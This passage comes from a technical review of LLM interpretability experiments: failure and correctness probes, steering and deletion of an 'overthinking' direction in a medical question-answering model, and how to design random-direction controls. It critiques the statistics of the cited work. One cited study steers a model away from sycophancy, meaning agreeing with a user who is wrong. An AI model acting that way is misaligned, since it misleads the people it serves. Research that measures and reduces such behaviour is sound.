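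Later work found the same pattern with other methods. In *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation* (2023), existing removal methods also did more damage to a clean BERT model when the concept and the task were more strongly correlated. In the paper's example, the main task is to detect smiling in photographs of faces, and the concept to remove is glasses. Existing methods changed pixels that belonged to the smile as well as to the glasses. To address this, the paper estimates the concept's directions and the task's directions together. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) points out that earlier methods kept more task information only by giving up the guarantee that no linear classifier could still detect the concept, and looks for a way to have both.

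### How much correlation is too much?

When a direction is fitted as a difference in means, we can calculate how much of a correlated feature it picks up. Suppose two features, A and B, are equally strong, at right angles, and each present in half of the examples. If their correlation is ρ, the average of B differs between examples with and without A by ρ times as much as the average of A does. Deleting the direction fitted to A then removes a fraction ρ²/(1 + ρ²) of the reading of B, which is about 1% at a correlation of 0.1, 20% at 0.5 and 45% at 0.9.

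Mueller and colleagues measured how such correlations affect probes and sparse autoencoders. They selected training sets from 382,884 generated sentences so that two properties, such as positive sentiment and a scientific subject, occurred together increasingly often. They trained only the probes and autoencoders on these sets and left the two language models unchanged, so any change in the results came from how the researchers estimated the features.

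They scored each method by the correlation between its output and the true property. Probes had the best scores, which stayed fairly steady until the correlation between the two properties in the training sentences reached about 0.5, then declined. Most of the autoencoders also got worse above 0.5. One kind, which learns from differences between pairs of activations, did not get much worse until the two properties always occurred together. In theory, a few examples in which one property occurs without the other are enough to separate them, but most methods needed many more. Mueller and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers look for properties correlated with the one they are studying.

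Correlated training data did not consistently make steering less selective, perhaps because selectivity was already poor at a correlation of 0.1. When the correlation in the autoencoders' training data increased from 0.1 to 0.9, the average ratio of intended to unintended effects stayed the same or rose in five of six comparisons. For the autoencoder trained on differences, the ratio rose from 0.33 to 0.62 in Pythia-70M but fell from 0.30 to 0.25 in Gemma-2-2B. Mueller and colleagues steered only with autoencoder components, so their results don't show how much selectivity a probe direction or a mean difference would have lost.

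Failure directions are probably at the difficult end of this range. Sentiment and subject area need not go together, so a researcher can generate as many negative sentences about science as needed. It is much harder to collect failed answers in which the work on the task was as good as in the correct ones.

### Comparing answers to the same question

Researchers can remove some of the contamination by comparing correct and failed answers to the same question. A language model that samples its words at random often gets a question right on one attempt and wrong on another. Subtracting the activation on one attempt from the activation on the other cancels whatever the question contributes equally to both, such as its topic, length and difficulty.

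Questions that a model gets wrong differ in many ways from those it gets right, and a direction fitted to failures can pick up any of these differences. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) describes a benchmark that combines easy questions about events before the end of a model's training data with questions about later events. Nearly all the correct answers would be to questions about the earlier period, so a probe for correctness could succeed by detecting that a question mentions 2025. The paper breaks this link between date and correctness by adding obscure questions about the earlier period, which the model also gets wrong.

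Difficulty is a more common confound. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) trained a probe on the first 48 tokens of a model's reasoning about logic puzzles, before the model had stated an answer. On 1,164 questions, the probe ranked a random correct attempt above a random incorrect one 68% of the time. A classifier that used only the model's token probabilities and six facts about the question, such as its length and the number of proof steps, did equally well. In 73 pairs of correct and incorrect attempts at the same question, the probe still ranked the correct one higher 74% of the time, so it had picked up more than difficulty.

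The remaining signal was not clearly about correctness either. Over a larger set of 237 pairs, the probe chose the correct attempt 76% of the time when the incorrect one stated its answer first, and 52% of the time otherwise. It may have detected attempts that were heading for an early answer. A simple classifier based on the words in the same 48 tokens did about as well as the probe. On school mathematics problems, the probe was right in 53% of pairs, not clearly better than chance. Pairing attempts at the same question therefore still leaves differences between the attempts, such as their wording and how soon they reach a conclusion.

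A direction fitted to failures can also pick up the model's opinion of its answer. In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, Lu (2026) sampled eight answers to each of several thousand questions about mathematics and films, and kept one correct and one incorrect answer per question. Lu then asked the model whether each answer was right. The direction was the difference in means between correct and incorrect answers on one subject, computed without using these judgements. When Lu applied it to the other subject, it tended to score wrong answers that the model had accepted above correct answers that it had rejected. This happened in all eight tests, two for each of four models, with the wrong answer scoring higher in 57% to 87% of comparisons.

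Lu kept only questions on which the model judged both answers with high confidence, so the results do not show how often such conflicts arise in ordinary use. Lu also did not delete or steer along any of the directions, but deleting this "correctness" direction might mostly remove the model's confidence in its answer.

Taking the correct and failed answers from the same questions does not remove the contamination in the table. The states (2, 0) and (1, 1) could easily come from two attempts at one question, one that found the evidence and one that found less of it, and their difference would still be (−1, 1). Liu matched answers in this way, and about 88% of each resulting direction still lay along a general difference between incorrect and correct answers.

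To isolate f, a researcher needs examples in which f changes and t does not. Subtracting (2, 0) from (2, 1) gives exactly (0, 1). These could be two equally well-reasoned answers, with the network recording a failure in only one of them. If the data contain no such examples, no choice of probe or average can separate the two features. Haufe and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about brain recordings. Two processes may be correlated because of how the brain works, or only because the experimenter presented their triggers together. Analysing the recordings cannot reveal which, so the experimenter has to change one process without the other.

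## What happened when an "overthinking" direction was removed from a medical question-answering model?

Liu deleted a direction fitted to one kind of failure from a medical question-answering model, and accuracy fell by 3.6 percentage points. Liu wanted to know whether editing the activations can correct a failure that a probe can detect, so most of the experiments were attempts to improve the model's answers. These attempts failed, and Liu used the deletion to help explain why.

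### What counts as overthinking

The model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers. The questions came from MedQA, a collection of multiple-choice medical exam questions, with 10,178 for training and 1,273 for testing. Liu had the model reason through each training question ten times at a temperature of 0.8, a setting that makes its choice of words fairly random. If at least six of the ten answers were right, Liu labelled any wrong answer of more than 200 tokens "overthinking". Overthinking answers made up 31% of the model's 34,532 wrong answers.

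More than 99% of the wrong answers were longer than 200 tokens, so the length requirement hardly matters. An overthinking answer is therefore in effect a wrong answer to a question the model usually gets right. Liu uses the label to describe behaviour and makes no claim about what goes on inside the model. Some of these answers may simply have been unlucky samples.

The label also depends mostly on the question, since every long wrong answer to the same question gets the same label. A probe could therefore do well by recognising easy questions. To check this, Liu trained a probe on activations from the end of the question, before the model began to answer. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on the two groups, was 54.4%, compared with 50% for guessing. Question difficulty is therefore hard to detect before the answer starts, but it could become easier to detect as the model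 works through the problem.

For the main probe, Liu collected 2,000 overthinking answers, 4,000 other wrong answers and 6,000 correct answers to the same questions, and recorded the activation at the last token of each. The probe distinguished overthinking answers from other wrong answers with 71.6% accuracy. Always guessing "not overthinking" would have scored 66.7%, because two thirds of the wrong answers were not overthinking answers. The probe correctly classified 90% of the other wrong answers but only 34% of the overthinking answers.

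The abstract gives 71.6% as the balanced accuracy, but the results section gives 62.3%. Liu compares the 71.6% with 54.4% for the probe at the end of the question, an improvement of about 17 points. When both figures are balanced accuracy, the improvement is about 8 points. The signal is too strong to be chance, but it is weak.

### Steering towards correct answers

Liu steered the model along difference-in-means directions while it answered the test questions at a temperature of 0.1. Each direction pointed from the average of one kind of wrong answer to the average of the correct answers.

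An edit at layer 16 using directions matched to the kind of failure lowered accuracy by 0.2 points. The reported percentages imply that it corrected about 142 wrong answers and made about 144 right answers wrong. Liu also tried probe weights instead of mean differences, several layers at once, directions taken from the end of the question, and subspaces of up to five dimensions. None of the 29 configurations tested improved accuracy significantly.

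In the full results, seven of the 29 changes were statistically significant losses, although the abstract describes all 29 as having roughly no effect. Most of the seven came from pushing along a general correctness direction instead of one for a particular failure. The other 22 changes ranged from −2.6 to +1.8 points. In a separate experiment on 300 questions, steering with a fixed difference-in-means direction, at the same strength as the −0.2 result, caused a loss of 8.0 points (p = 0.018). The experiments therefore support "no reliable benefit" better than "no effect".

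One reason for the failure may be that the answers varied so much. Within each group, the spread of activations was two to four times the distance between the group averages. Even when Liu moved the overthinking activations by the full difference between the averages, only 58% ended up closer to the correct group. A fixed shift that suits the average failed answer can be wrong for many individual ones.

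The largest loss came from the component that the three failure directions had in common. Adding it lowered accuracy by 12.1 points, from 65.1% to 53.0%, although the push was towards the average correct answer. The size of the push alone probably doesn't explain the damage, because accuracy rose by only 0.5 points when Liu pushed equally hard along a shared direction taken from the end of the question. That direction was nearly at right angles to the directions from finished answers. The later layers are evidently sensitive to movement along the component shared by the failure directions, but this could be because they read task content there, a record of failure, or both.

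To check that the code worked, Liu used it to steer the refusal of requests, a behaviour that other researchers had already steered successfully. Steering towards refusal produced more refusals than steering away from it on seven of 50 borderline prompts, and did not produce fewer on any.

Other researchers have also found errors that they could detect but not correct. In *Readable but Not Controllable*, Vankadar (2026) found that medical hallucination was easy to detect from a model's activations, but that steering the neurons most associated with it did not easily correct it. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) trained a model of only 3 million parameters to solve arithmetic puzzles by trying moves and backtracking. By the end of a solution, a probe could rank a successful attempt above an unsuccessful one about 94% of the time. Steering produced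 no consistent gain, even with vectors optimised directly to make correct final answers more likely. In the main tests on attention heads, the best results corrected five answers out of 256 but made three or four correct ones wrong.

These results show that a direction can help detect failures without helping to correct them. They do not show whether the models use the information about failure that they represent, since a model could use it in a way that a fixed change to its activations does not improve.

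### Deleting the direction

Liu then deleted the overthinking direction at layer 16. Accuracy on the 1,273 test questions fell from about 67.1% to 63.5%. The deletion corrected 131 wrong answers and made 177 right answers wrong. McNemar's test gave a p-value of 0.010, which is the probability of a split at least this uneven if both kinds of change were equally likely.

| Edit at layer 16 | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled | Change in accuracy (points) |
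|---|---|---|---|
| Add a direction matched to the failure | about 142 | about 144 | −0.2 |
| Add the shared failure component | about 125 | about 279 | −12.1 |
| Delete the overthinking direction | 131 | 177 | −3.6 |
| Apply a learned nonlinear edit | 140 | 104 | +2.8 |

Liu's abstract describes the deletion as "LEACE concept erasure". LEACE makes the smallest change needed to stop any linear classifier from recovering a concept. According to a footnote, Liu did not run the full method, and the name is left over from older code. The 3.6-point drop is therefore the effect of deleting a mean difference, and full LEACE might have done less damage.

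Liu also tried a "whitened" variant, which adjusts the direction for how activations vary within each group. Deleting that direction lowered the score by 2.1 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.12). Liu suggests that whitening partly separated the overthinking signal from the computation the task needs.

A simpler explanation may be that deleting the whitened direction did less damage because it removed less of the difference between the group averages. The whitened direction had an overlap of 0.86 with the original one, so deleting it leaves about half of the distance between the averages in place (√(1 − 0.86²) ≈ 0.51). The two results may also differ only by chance, since they are 1.5 points apart and each has a standard error of roughly 1.4 points.

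### How reliable is the drop?

The unedited model's accuracy ranged from 64.0% to 67.4% across the runs that Liu used as baselines for steering and deletion. The baseline for the deletion happened to be near the top of that range. The edited model scored 63.5%, only half a percentage point below the lowest unedited score.

The significance test allows for some of this. If 308 answers change and each change is equally likely to be a correction or a loss, the difference between the two counts has a standard deviation of √308, or about 17.5 questions. The observed difference of 46 is 2.6 times as large. This calculation assumes the changes are independent, so it would miss any other difference between the two runs that shifted many answers the same way.

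A second unedited run would have shown how many answers change without any edit. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) reports such a comparison for four models on school mathematics problems. When the models always chose the most probable token, 1.2% to 2.3% of outcomes changed between identical runs, about evenly in both directions. Liu's runs must have been noisier, because accuracy cannot move by 3.4 points unless at least 3.4% of outcomes change. But 24% of outcomes changed after the deletion, so the edit probably caused many of the changes.

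Liu also compared the overthinking direction with ten random directions, using 300 of the questions. Deleting the random directions changed accuracy by +0.3 points on average, ranging from −2.0 to +3.3. Deleting the overthinking direction lowered accuracy by 3.9 points, more than deleting any of the random ones did. (Since 3.9% of 300 is not a whole number, the analysis may have left out some questions.) The right comparison uses the same 300 questions, where the overthinking result is 4.2 points below the random average. The main text instead compares the random average with the 3.6-point loss on the full test set.

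Liu reports p < 0.02 for the comparison with random directions. Ten controls cannot support a value that low without an assumption about how random results are distributed. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, show that if b of m random controls give a result at least as extreme as the observed one, the exact p-value is

(b + 1)/(m + 1)

Here b is 0 and m is 10, so the p-value is 1/11, or about 0.09. If the overthinking direction were no different from a random one, it would have a one in eleven chance of doing the most damage. Liu would have needed at least 19 controls to reach 0.05 and 99 to reach 0.01.

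Together, the full test and the random comparison make it more likely than not that deleting this direction does some harm. The size of the harm is much less certain. Liu deleted the direction at only one layer of one model, on one set of questions. Liu repeated the probing and steering experiments on a second model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but not the deletion. Even with many more controls, random directions would be a weak comparison, because most of them carry little information that the task needs.

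### Two readings of the damage

If the damage is real, it still has more than one explanation. An appendix to the paper gives two and calls them equally consistent with the results:

- The overthinking direction shares a subspace with computation that the task needs, so deleting it disturbs both.
- The direction is causally required for correct reasoning, so deleting it removes information that the model needs.

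The introduction goes further and presents the damage as causal evidence that the overthinking signal is "entangled with task computation rather than merely correlational". But the same damage could occur if the signal were merely correlated with whatever the task needs. The discussion section acknowledges that the data cannot distinguish between these two explanations.

Under the shared-subspace reading, the overlap may be in the model itself, as in case A, and would then remain however good the examples were. Or it may be only in the fitted direction, because overthinking answers may also contain worse medical reasoning than correct ones. In that case, better-matched examples could yield a direction that does no damage when deleted.

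Under the causal-requirement reading, the model needs something along the direction, but that could be medical evidence, confidence in an answer, or a record that the reasoning is going wrong. The model would be using the feature the direction is named for only in the last case.

The deletion spoiled 177 answers, all of which were correct in the unedited run, so none of them was an overthinking failure. In case B, where the network used its record of failure, deleting that record had no effect when no failure was present. The damage to correct answers therefore seems to favour the shared-content reading.

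But in case B, an answer with no failure has a value of exactly zero along the failure direction. In a real model, correct answers may have a large value along it, which later layers could use as a signal that the reasoning is going well. Deleting the direction would remove that signal too. Some of the 177 answers would probably have changed anyway in a second run of the unedited model.

### Does the direction still mean overthinking during an answer?

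Liu fitted the direction to activations at the end of finished answers, but the deletion happens while the model is still writing its answer. The same position along the direction may mean something different at that stage.

Another of Liu's experiments gives a reason for doubt. Liu trained a probe to predict whether an answer was correct, using the last tokens of finished answers, also at layer 16, and used the probe to decide when to steer. While the model was still writing, the probe scored the answer as more likely wrong than right at 93% of tokens, yet the unedited model got 60% of those questions right. The probe's scores evidently meant something different partway through an answer than at the end.

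The change of temperature raises a similar problem, because Liu fitted the directions to answers sampled at 0.8 but tested the edits at 0.1. Liu also computed a general direction at each temperature from the difference between correct and incorrect answers. Around layer 16, the two directions had an average overlap of only 0.41, and differences in sample size or in the mix of failures did not explain the low overlap. If the overthinking direction changes as much as this general one, Liu deleted a direction quite different from the one that would have separated the groups at 0.1.

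Deleting a failure direction may also damage the model's answers while leaving most of the information about the failure in place. In a separate analysis, Liu deleted all three failure directions from stored activations and tested whether a classifier could still tell the three kinds of failure apart. When Liu fitted the directions on one half of the data and tested on the other, the classifier's accuracy fell by only 0.2 points.

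### What the 88% overlap measures

Liu's main geometric argument for entanglement is that the overthinking direction has an "85–88% overlap with task-critical computation", with the higher figure for Llama. This overlap comes from the specificity ratio, a measure Liu devised. Liu averaged the directions for the three kinds of failure (overthinking, factual errors and broken reasoning), then split each direction into a part along that average and a part perpendicular to it. The specificity ratio is the perpendicular part's share of the direction's squared length. Liu reports a ratio of 0.119, so about 88% of the squared length lies along the average.

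The average includes the overthinking direction itself, which guarantees some overlap. If three unit vectors all have the same overlap c with one another, the share of each that lies along their average is

(1 + 2c)/3

Three directions at right angles to one another would have c = 0, but each would still have a third of its squared length along the average. Liu reports that the three failure directions had an average overlap of 0.82, which gives (1 + 2 × 0.82)/3 = 0.88. The 88% is therefore nearly the same fact as the 0.82 overlap, expressed on another scale, and not independent evidence of entanglement.

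The three directions resemble one another, which is not surprising because each is the difference between correct answers and some kind of wrong answer. Their shared part could reflect the quality of the medical reasoning, but also the model's confidence or the way a successful answer tends to end.

Liu tested the ratio by shuffling the failure labels among the wrong answers 10,000 times. The shuffled ratios averaged 0.370, and the observed 0.119 was lower than all of them. This comparison is hard to interpret because shuffling makes the three groups of wrong answers more alike, which by itself should make their directions overlap more and the ratio smaller. Shuffling labels also cannot show what the common direction contains.

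Liu also tried to avoid comparing wrong answers with correct ones by subtracting the average activation for factual errors from the average for overthinking answers. The resulting direction had an overlap of 0.86 with the general correctness direction. But the definition of overthinking makes this result likely. Overthinking answers come from questions the model got right 78% of the time, compared with about 28% for the other two kinds of failure. The subtraction therefore compares questions that are easy for the model with ones that are hard, and activations may well look more like those of correct answers when the question is easy.

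To show that the direction overlaps with task-critical computation, Liu would need to identify part of that computation, such as the weights that turn medical evidence into a choice of option, and show that it reads the direction. The specificity ratio compares feature directions with one another, so it doesn't measure the overlap with a reader, which is r·d in the linear examples. Removing a direction that overlaps heavily with another feature's direction can leave the task unharmed, as the example with reader (1, −0.75) showed.

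Lu also found direct evidence that correctness directions in four models, including this one, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, tend to follow the model's own judgement of its answer rather than whether the answer is correct. Lu fitted separate directions for correctness and for that judgement on mathematics questions, then tested both on questions about films, using cases where the model's judgement was wrong. The judgement direction ranked answers the model accepted above answers it rejected 82% of the time. The correctness direction ranked right answers above wrong ones only 22% of the time, far worse than chance. Neither subject was medical, but Liu's shared axis could likewise consist largely of the model's confidence.

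### What the learned edit adds

All the edits so far move activations along directions fixed in advance. Liu also trained a small neural network to choose a different change for each activation. It compresses the activation's 4,096 numbers to 64, applies a nonlinear function, expands the result back to 4,096 numbers, and adds them to the original activation. Liu trained it on 3,200 stored activations to move those from overthinking answers towards the average for correct answers, with a penalty for changing those from correct answers.

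At layer 16, this edit raised accuracy from 66.8% to 69.7%. It corrected 140 answers and made 104 correct ones wrong (p = 0.025). Because no fixed direction had produced a significant gain, Liu concludes that a nonlinear edit can partly separate the failure signal from the content the task needs. If so, fixed directions fall short partly because they apply the same change to every answer, and developers may be able to correct some of the model's errors without retraining it.

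The improvement is still uncertain because it comes from one comparison and would not be statistically significant after correcting for the 29 linear configurations. Liu argues that no correction is needed because the learned edit is a separate kind of intervention. In other experiments in the paper, after a small change in how the software prepared the prompt, the unedited model scored 68.9%, less than a percentage point below the edited model. Liu does not report a comparison with a network trained on shuffled labels, which would show how much of the gain came from the failure signal.

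Even a well-established improvement would not show how the original model works, because a learned edit can create a connection that the model never had. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a language model that has one extra neuron. The neuron records whether the subject of a sentence is masculine or feminine, but no other part of the model uses it. A different direction in the same layer controls whether the next verb is singular or plural.

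A researcher could learn an edit that links the two, so that copying the "feminine" value from one sentence into another changes "is" to "are". The experiment would suggest that the model uses gender to choose the verb form, although it does so only when the edit is in place. Sutter and colleagues call the result a parasite feature. Using linear edits, they found examples in trained models on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. They also cite earlier work showing that sufficiently flexible nonlinear edits can match any network to any algorithm.

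Liu's network could detect overthinking along a direction that the later layers don't use, then change the activation along another direction that they do use. In that case, the gain would show that the activation contains information useful for correcting answers, but not that the unedited model uses this information.

The gain also doesn't help to choose between the two readings of the deletion, because both allow for an improvement. If overthinking shares a subspace with medical content, a flexible edit might change the overthinking while sparing the medical content. If the model needs information along the direction to reason correctly, the same edit might restore that information in the answers where it was missing.

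### Why the model's activations can still help it abstain

Abstention requires much less of a probe. A system that abstains answers only when a score suggests that its answer is reliable, and otherwise leaves the question to someone else. The probe's score must be related to correctness, but the model does not have to use whatever the probe detects. Similarly, a thermometer can help a doctor decide which patients need attention, even though changing the reading would not cure them.

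Liu trained a probe at layer 21 to separate correct answers from incorrect ones. This probe has a different target and reads a different layer from the one that detects overthinking, although the abstract calls them the "same probe". On the test questions, it ranked a random correct answer above a random incorrect one 61% of the time. The best of five simpler measures, which used the uncertainty in the model's output probabilities or the length of its activations, did so 57% of the time (p = 0.009 for the difference).

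This modest advantage was somewhat useful for choosing which questions to answer. When the system answered only the 60% of questions with the highest scores, its accuracy on them was 72.3%, 5.5 points higher than on the full set. Taking the most common of ten sampled answers did slightly better, at 72.7%, and answered every question, but took ten times as much computation. Asking the model to state its confidence also gave a better ranking than the probe (63.5%), but the changed prompt lowered the accuracy of the answers by 5.7 points. The probe only reads the activations, so it cannot harm the answers in this way.

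The probe would be equally useful under either reading of the deletion. It could also work by recognising easy questions or detecting the model's confidence, as long as these remained related to correctness, but that relation can change. On held-out answers from the training questions, sampled at a temperature of 0.8, the probe ranked correct answers above incorrect ones 72% of the time. This fell to 61% on the test questions, a drop Liu attributes mostly to the change in temperature and in the proportion of correct answers. A developer who changed how the model generates answers would need to retest the probe before relying on it.

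## What does a comparison with random directions rule out?

Researchers usually check an ablation result by repeating the experiment with random directions. They draw each entry of a vector from a normal distribution, scale the vector to length one, and delete that direction at the same layers and token positions. If this does little harm, they can reject the explanation that deleting any single dimension would have done as much harm. Liu used ten random directions for this check on the overthinking result.

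*Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) applies the control to 472 concept-model pairs, using ten random directions for each. On average, deleting the concept's direction removed 66.3% of the separation between examples with and without the concept, while deleting random directions removed almost none. This contrast is less informative than it looks, because a direction fitted to separate two groups necessarily captures much of their separation.

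### How little a random direction removes

In an n-dimensional space, the variances of the activations along any n perpendicular directions add up to the total variance. A random direction is equally likely to point any way, so on average the variance along it is 1/n of the total, or about 0.024% for activations with 4,096 dimensions.

Fitted directions carry far more variance than random ones. Zhao (2025), in *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces*, rated 636 sentences on a scale from despair to compassion and fitted a direction to the ratings in each of five models. The fitted directions carried 1.63% to 4.82% of the variance, while random directions averaged 0.049% to 0.259%. The gap was widest in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, where deleting the fitted direction removed almost 100 times as much variance as deleting a typical random one.

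If an activation lies along a reader r, deleting a random direction u lowers the reading by a fraction (r·u)², which also averages 1/n. In case A, deleting the failure direction lowered the reading by 36%, even though the network does not use the failure feature. In 4,096 dimensions, that is nearly 1,500 times the average loss from deleting a random direction. Deleting almost any direction that overlaps noticeably with something the network reads would lower that reading far more than deleting a random direction.

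Deleting a random direction is not always harmless, however. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) deleted a direction fitted to the preferences of Gemma-3-27B-IT and had the model choose again between pairs of options. The model made the same choice 98% to 99% of the time. Deleting random directions instead lowered agreement to between 75% and 96%. The paper suggests that the model spreads its choice over many directions, some of which a random deletion disturbs. It also suggests that one dimension out of 5,376 may be too few to matter, but each random deletion also removed only one dimension, and these deletions did change choices.

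A possible reason is that the 1/n rule for variance leaves out whatever is the same in every activation. If all activations share a large constant component, deleting a random direction will usually remove a little of it. Training does not push a probe toward that component, because it does not help to tell examples apart. Researchers therefore need to measure the effect of random deletions in each model rather than assume it is close to zero.

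### Matching the amount removed

A fairer control deletes random directions that carry about as much variance as the fitted direction. Jiang tried this on small networks trained either to track whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones or to count how deeply brackets are nested. For each network, Jiang drew 10,000 random directions and kept the 200 closest in variance to the probe direction, aiming for a difference of at most 20%. In an appendix covering four combinations of network and task, deleting the probe direction lowered accuracy by 19% to 69% on average, while deleting the matched directions lowered it by less than 0.01%. The main text gives smaller losses for the probe direction, at most 4.9% on the bit strings and about a third on the brackets, but the contrast on the brackets is still large.

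The match was probably looser than intended. Jiang widened the 20% band when fewer than 200 directions fell inside it, and reports that most probe directions carried tens of times the variance of a random one. Even if all the variance in these 128-dimensional activations lay along a single direction, only 2% of random vectors, or 200 in 10,000, would carry more than 5.4 times the average. Many of the "matched" controls must therefore have removed much less variance than the probe direction did.

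Rescaling the random vectors avoids the search. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) describes a test on Chameleon-7B, a model trained on both images and text. At each token, the control subtracted a vector in a random direction, with the same length as the vector removed along a vision–language axis. Removing the axis from the first eight layers had an effect of +15.2 percentage points on the outcome measure. The 20 rescaled controls averaged −1.9 points, with a standard deviation of 3.6, and none reached +15.2.

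Rescaling the random edit to match the size of the ablation, however, makes it closer to steering than to deletion. If an activation extends 2 units along the fitted direction and 0.1 along the random one, ablation brings the first component to zero, while the rescaled control subtracts 2 from the second and leaves it at −1.9.

### Principal components and shuffled labels

Both of those controls can still point into parts of the space that the network hardly uses. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) compared random directions with two alternatives that stay closer to the data. Its experiments used steering, but researchers could draw ablation directions in the same two ways.

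The direction under test was a difference in means for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. Luo and colleagues computed it from pairs of answers to the same prompt, one sycophantic and one not, and used it to make Qwen3-14B less sycophantic. They compared it with 320 directions of each of these kinds:

- random directions in the whole activation space
- random combinations of the top eight principal components, the eight directions along which the activations vary most
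- sign-randomised directions, computed from the same pairs after a coin toss for each pair decided which answer to subtract from which

They adjusted the strength of each direction so that all of them changed the model's next-word predictions on unrelated prompts by about the same amount. They measured this change by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. The real direction shifted the model's preference between answers by 4.23.

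| Control directions | Effect exceeded by 5% of controls | Controls that beat the real direction | Controls with an overlap of at least 0.5 with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0% |
| Top eight principal components | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 7.8% |
| Sign-randomised | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 25.3% |

Luo and colleagues had set a significance threshold of 0.01 in advance. The real direction's average effect met it against the first two kinds of control (p = 0.009 for each, after correction for multiple tests) but narrowly missed it against the third (p = 0.016). They later reconstructed the four sign-randomised directions that had larger effects than the real one and found that their overlaps with it were 0.80 to 0.93, so these controls were nearly copies of the direction they were meant to test.

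For example, suppose there are two pairs of answers, with differences of (1, 1) and (1, −1). Their average, (1, 0), is the original direction. If the coin tosses flip neither sign or both, the new average is (1, 0) or (−1, 0). If they flip only one, it is (0, 1) or (0, −1). So half of the randomised directions are the original direction or its exact opposite.

In general, the overlaps have a standard deviation of about

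A = rms(dᵢ·u) / rms(‖dᵢ‖)

Here dᵢ is the difference for pair i, u is the original direction, ‖dᵢ‖ is the length of dᵢ, and rms is the root mean square over pairs. In the example, A is 1/√2, or 0.71, which is exactly the standard deviation of the four equally likely overlaps (1, −1, 0 and 0). Using more pairs does not solve the problem, because the randomised average shrinks at the same rate along u as overall. Luo and colleagues estimated A at 0.61 for the sycophancy direction, and the measured standard deviation was 0.58. Across 21 combinations of data, model and layer, all using Qwen models, simulated values ranged from 0.44 to 0.92.

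Failing against sign-randomised controls is therefore weak evidence that a direction is unspecific, since some controls may contain most of that direction. In a later experiment, Luo and colleagues reversed the sign of exactly half the pairs in each block of 16. With the two pairs above, reversing exactly one would always give a direction at right angles to the original. A direction for continuing text in French passed this version of the test, along with the other two, in both Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

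The sycophancy results also show that a direction can beat random directions, and so pass the usual test, even when it is mostly different from the real direction. When Luo and colleagues pooled all 960 controls, those with an overlap of about 0.3 with the real direction had 73% of its effect on average. That is a larger effect than at least 95% of the random controls had. The exact percentage may not hold elsewhere, since the pool mixes three kinds of control and covers one behaviour at one layer.

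Labels can also be shuffled when the data are not paired. Zhao refitted the directions to shuffled ratings and deleted those instead. In one model, a newly trained probe then explained 78.9% of the variation in the ratings, compared with 79.1% before any deletion and 49.9% after deleting the real direction. The shuffled directions carried much less variance than the real one, so this control did not match the amount removed. Zhao also measured a probe's accuracy and not the effect on any later computation, so the result concerns where the ratings can be decoded, not whether a model uses them.

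### Matching the disruption to unrelated outputs

Two edits of the same length can disturb a network by very different amounts, so Luo and colleagues matched KL divergence instead of length. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) used both kinds of matching to test difference-in-means directions for seven behaviours in four models, covering 109 combinations of model, behaviour and steering strength. For the output-matched controls, Raj adjusted each random direction until its effect on prompts about the other six behaviours was within 10% of the real direction's effect.

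The real directions moved the probability of the intended answer by 12.4 percentage points on average. For every kind of control, the average in each model was within 1.5 points of zero. In Raj's 109 tests, the real direction's effect exceeded the 97.5th percentile of its controls' effects 105 times with length-matched controls, 92 times with disruption-matched controls, and only 79 times with shuffled-label controls. The last figure may be lower because some shuffled-label directions stay close to the original. Those directions have large effects, but about half of them point the opposite way, so their average effect is still near zero.

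Raj concludes that the effects are specific to the learned directions, but adds that this does not make a direction "a unique mechanistic representation of the behavior". The same caution applies to ablation.

Matching disruption is also harder for ablation than for steering, because researchers can adjust the strength of steering, but deletion always removes the whole component. They would have to search for directions whose deletion disturbs unrelated outputs by the right amount, or rescale the edit as in the Chameleon experiment.

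### Matched sparse-autoencoder features

As another control, researchers can compare the sparse autoencoder components they care about with others that are active equally often and equally strongly.

Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, made this kind of comparison in Gemma-2-2B. In one task, each prompt paired sets of arbitrary words with labels, and the model had to find one of those sets among distracting words and give its label. They selected nine components that were active on at least 90% of the examples and deleted them together. Accuracy fell to 18.4%, from a baseline of 100% because they used only questions the unedited model answered correctly. When they instead deleted other sets of nine, matched for how often and how strongly they fired, accuracy averaged 93.6% over 20 sets.

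Deleting the selected components did more harm than deleting a matched set did on average in all 12 combinations of task and autoencoder, though sometimes only slightly more. In the weakest case, accuracy was 95.7% after the targeted deletion and 98.3% after the matched ones. Hoang and colleagues conclude that the selected sets contribute causally to the tasks, and the results support this well. They chose the components for being active during the task, so their conclusion doesn't depend on identifying what concept the components represent.

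*Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar comparison for self-correction, in which a model pushed off course by steering corrects itself partway through an answer. Deleting 26 components associated with self-correction lowered its rate from 3.8% to 2.8%, while deleting matched components raised it slightly, to 4.2%. The comparison used only three matched sets, so ranking the targeted set among them cannot give a p-value below 1/4.

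Other designs match the size of the edit instead of the firing pattern. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) describes adding control components in random order until the vector they remove is about as long as the one under study. *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026), a study of suppressing personal information, addresses cases where random vectors had larger effects than the selected component. Random vectors might be disruptive merely because they are unlike anything the network produces, so its control steers with 20 other components from the same autoencoder at the same strength.

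### A shared direction passes too

All these controls test whether the harm is specific to the direction, but not which of the direction's contents caused it. Suppose the two features of case A, the task evidence t and the failure feature f, lie in a 4,096-dimensional activation, and the reader ignores the other 4,094 dimensions.

| Deleted direction | Loss in the reading of t |
|---|---|
| Failure direction | 36% |
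| Random direction | 0.02% on average |
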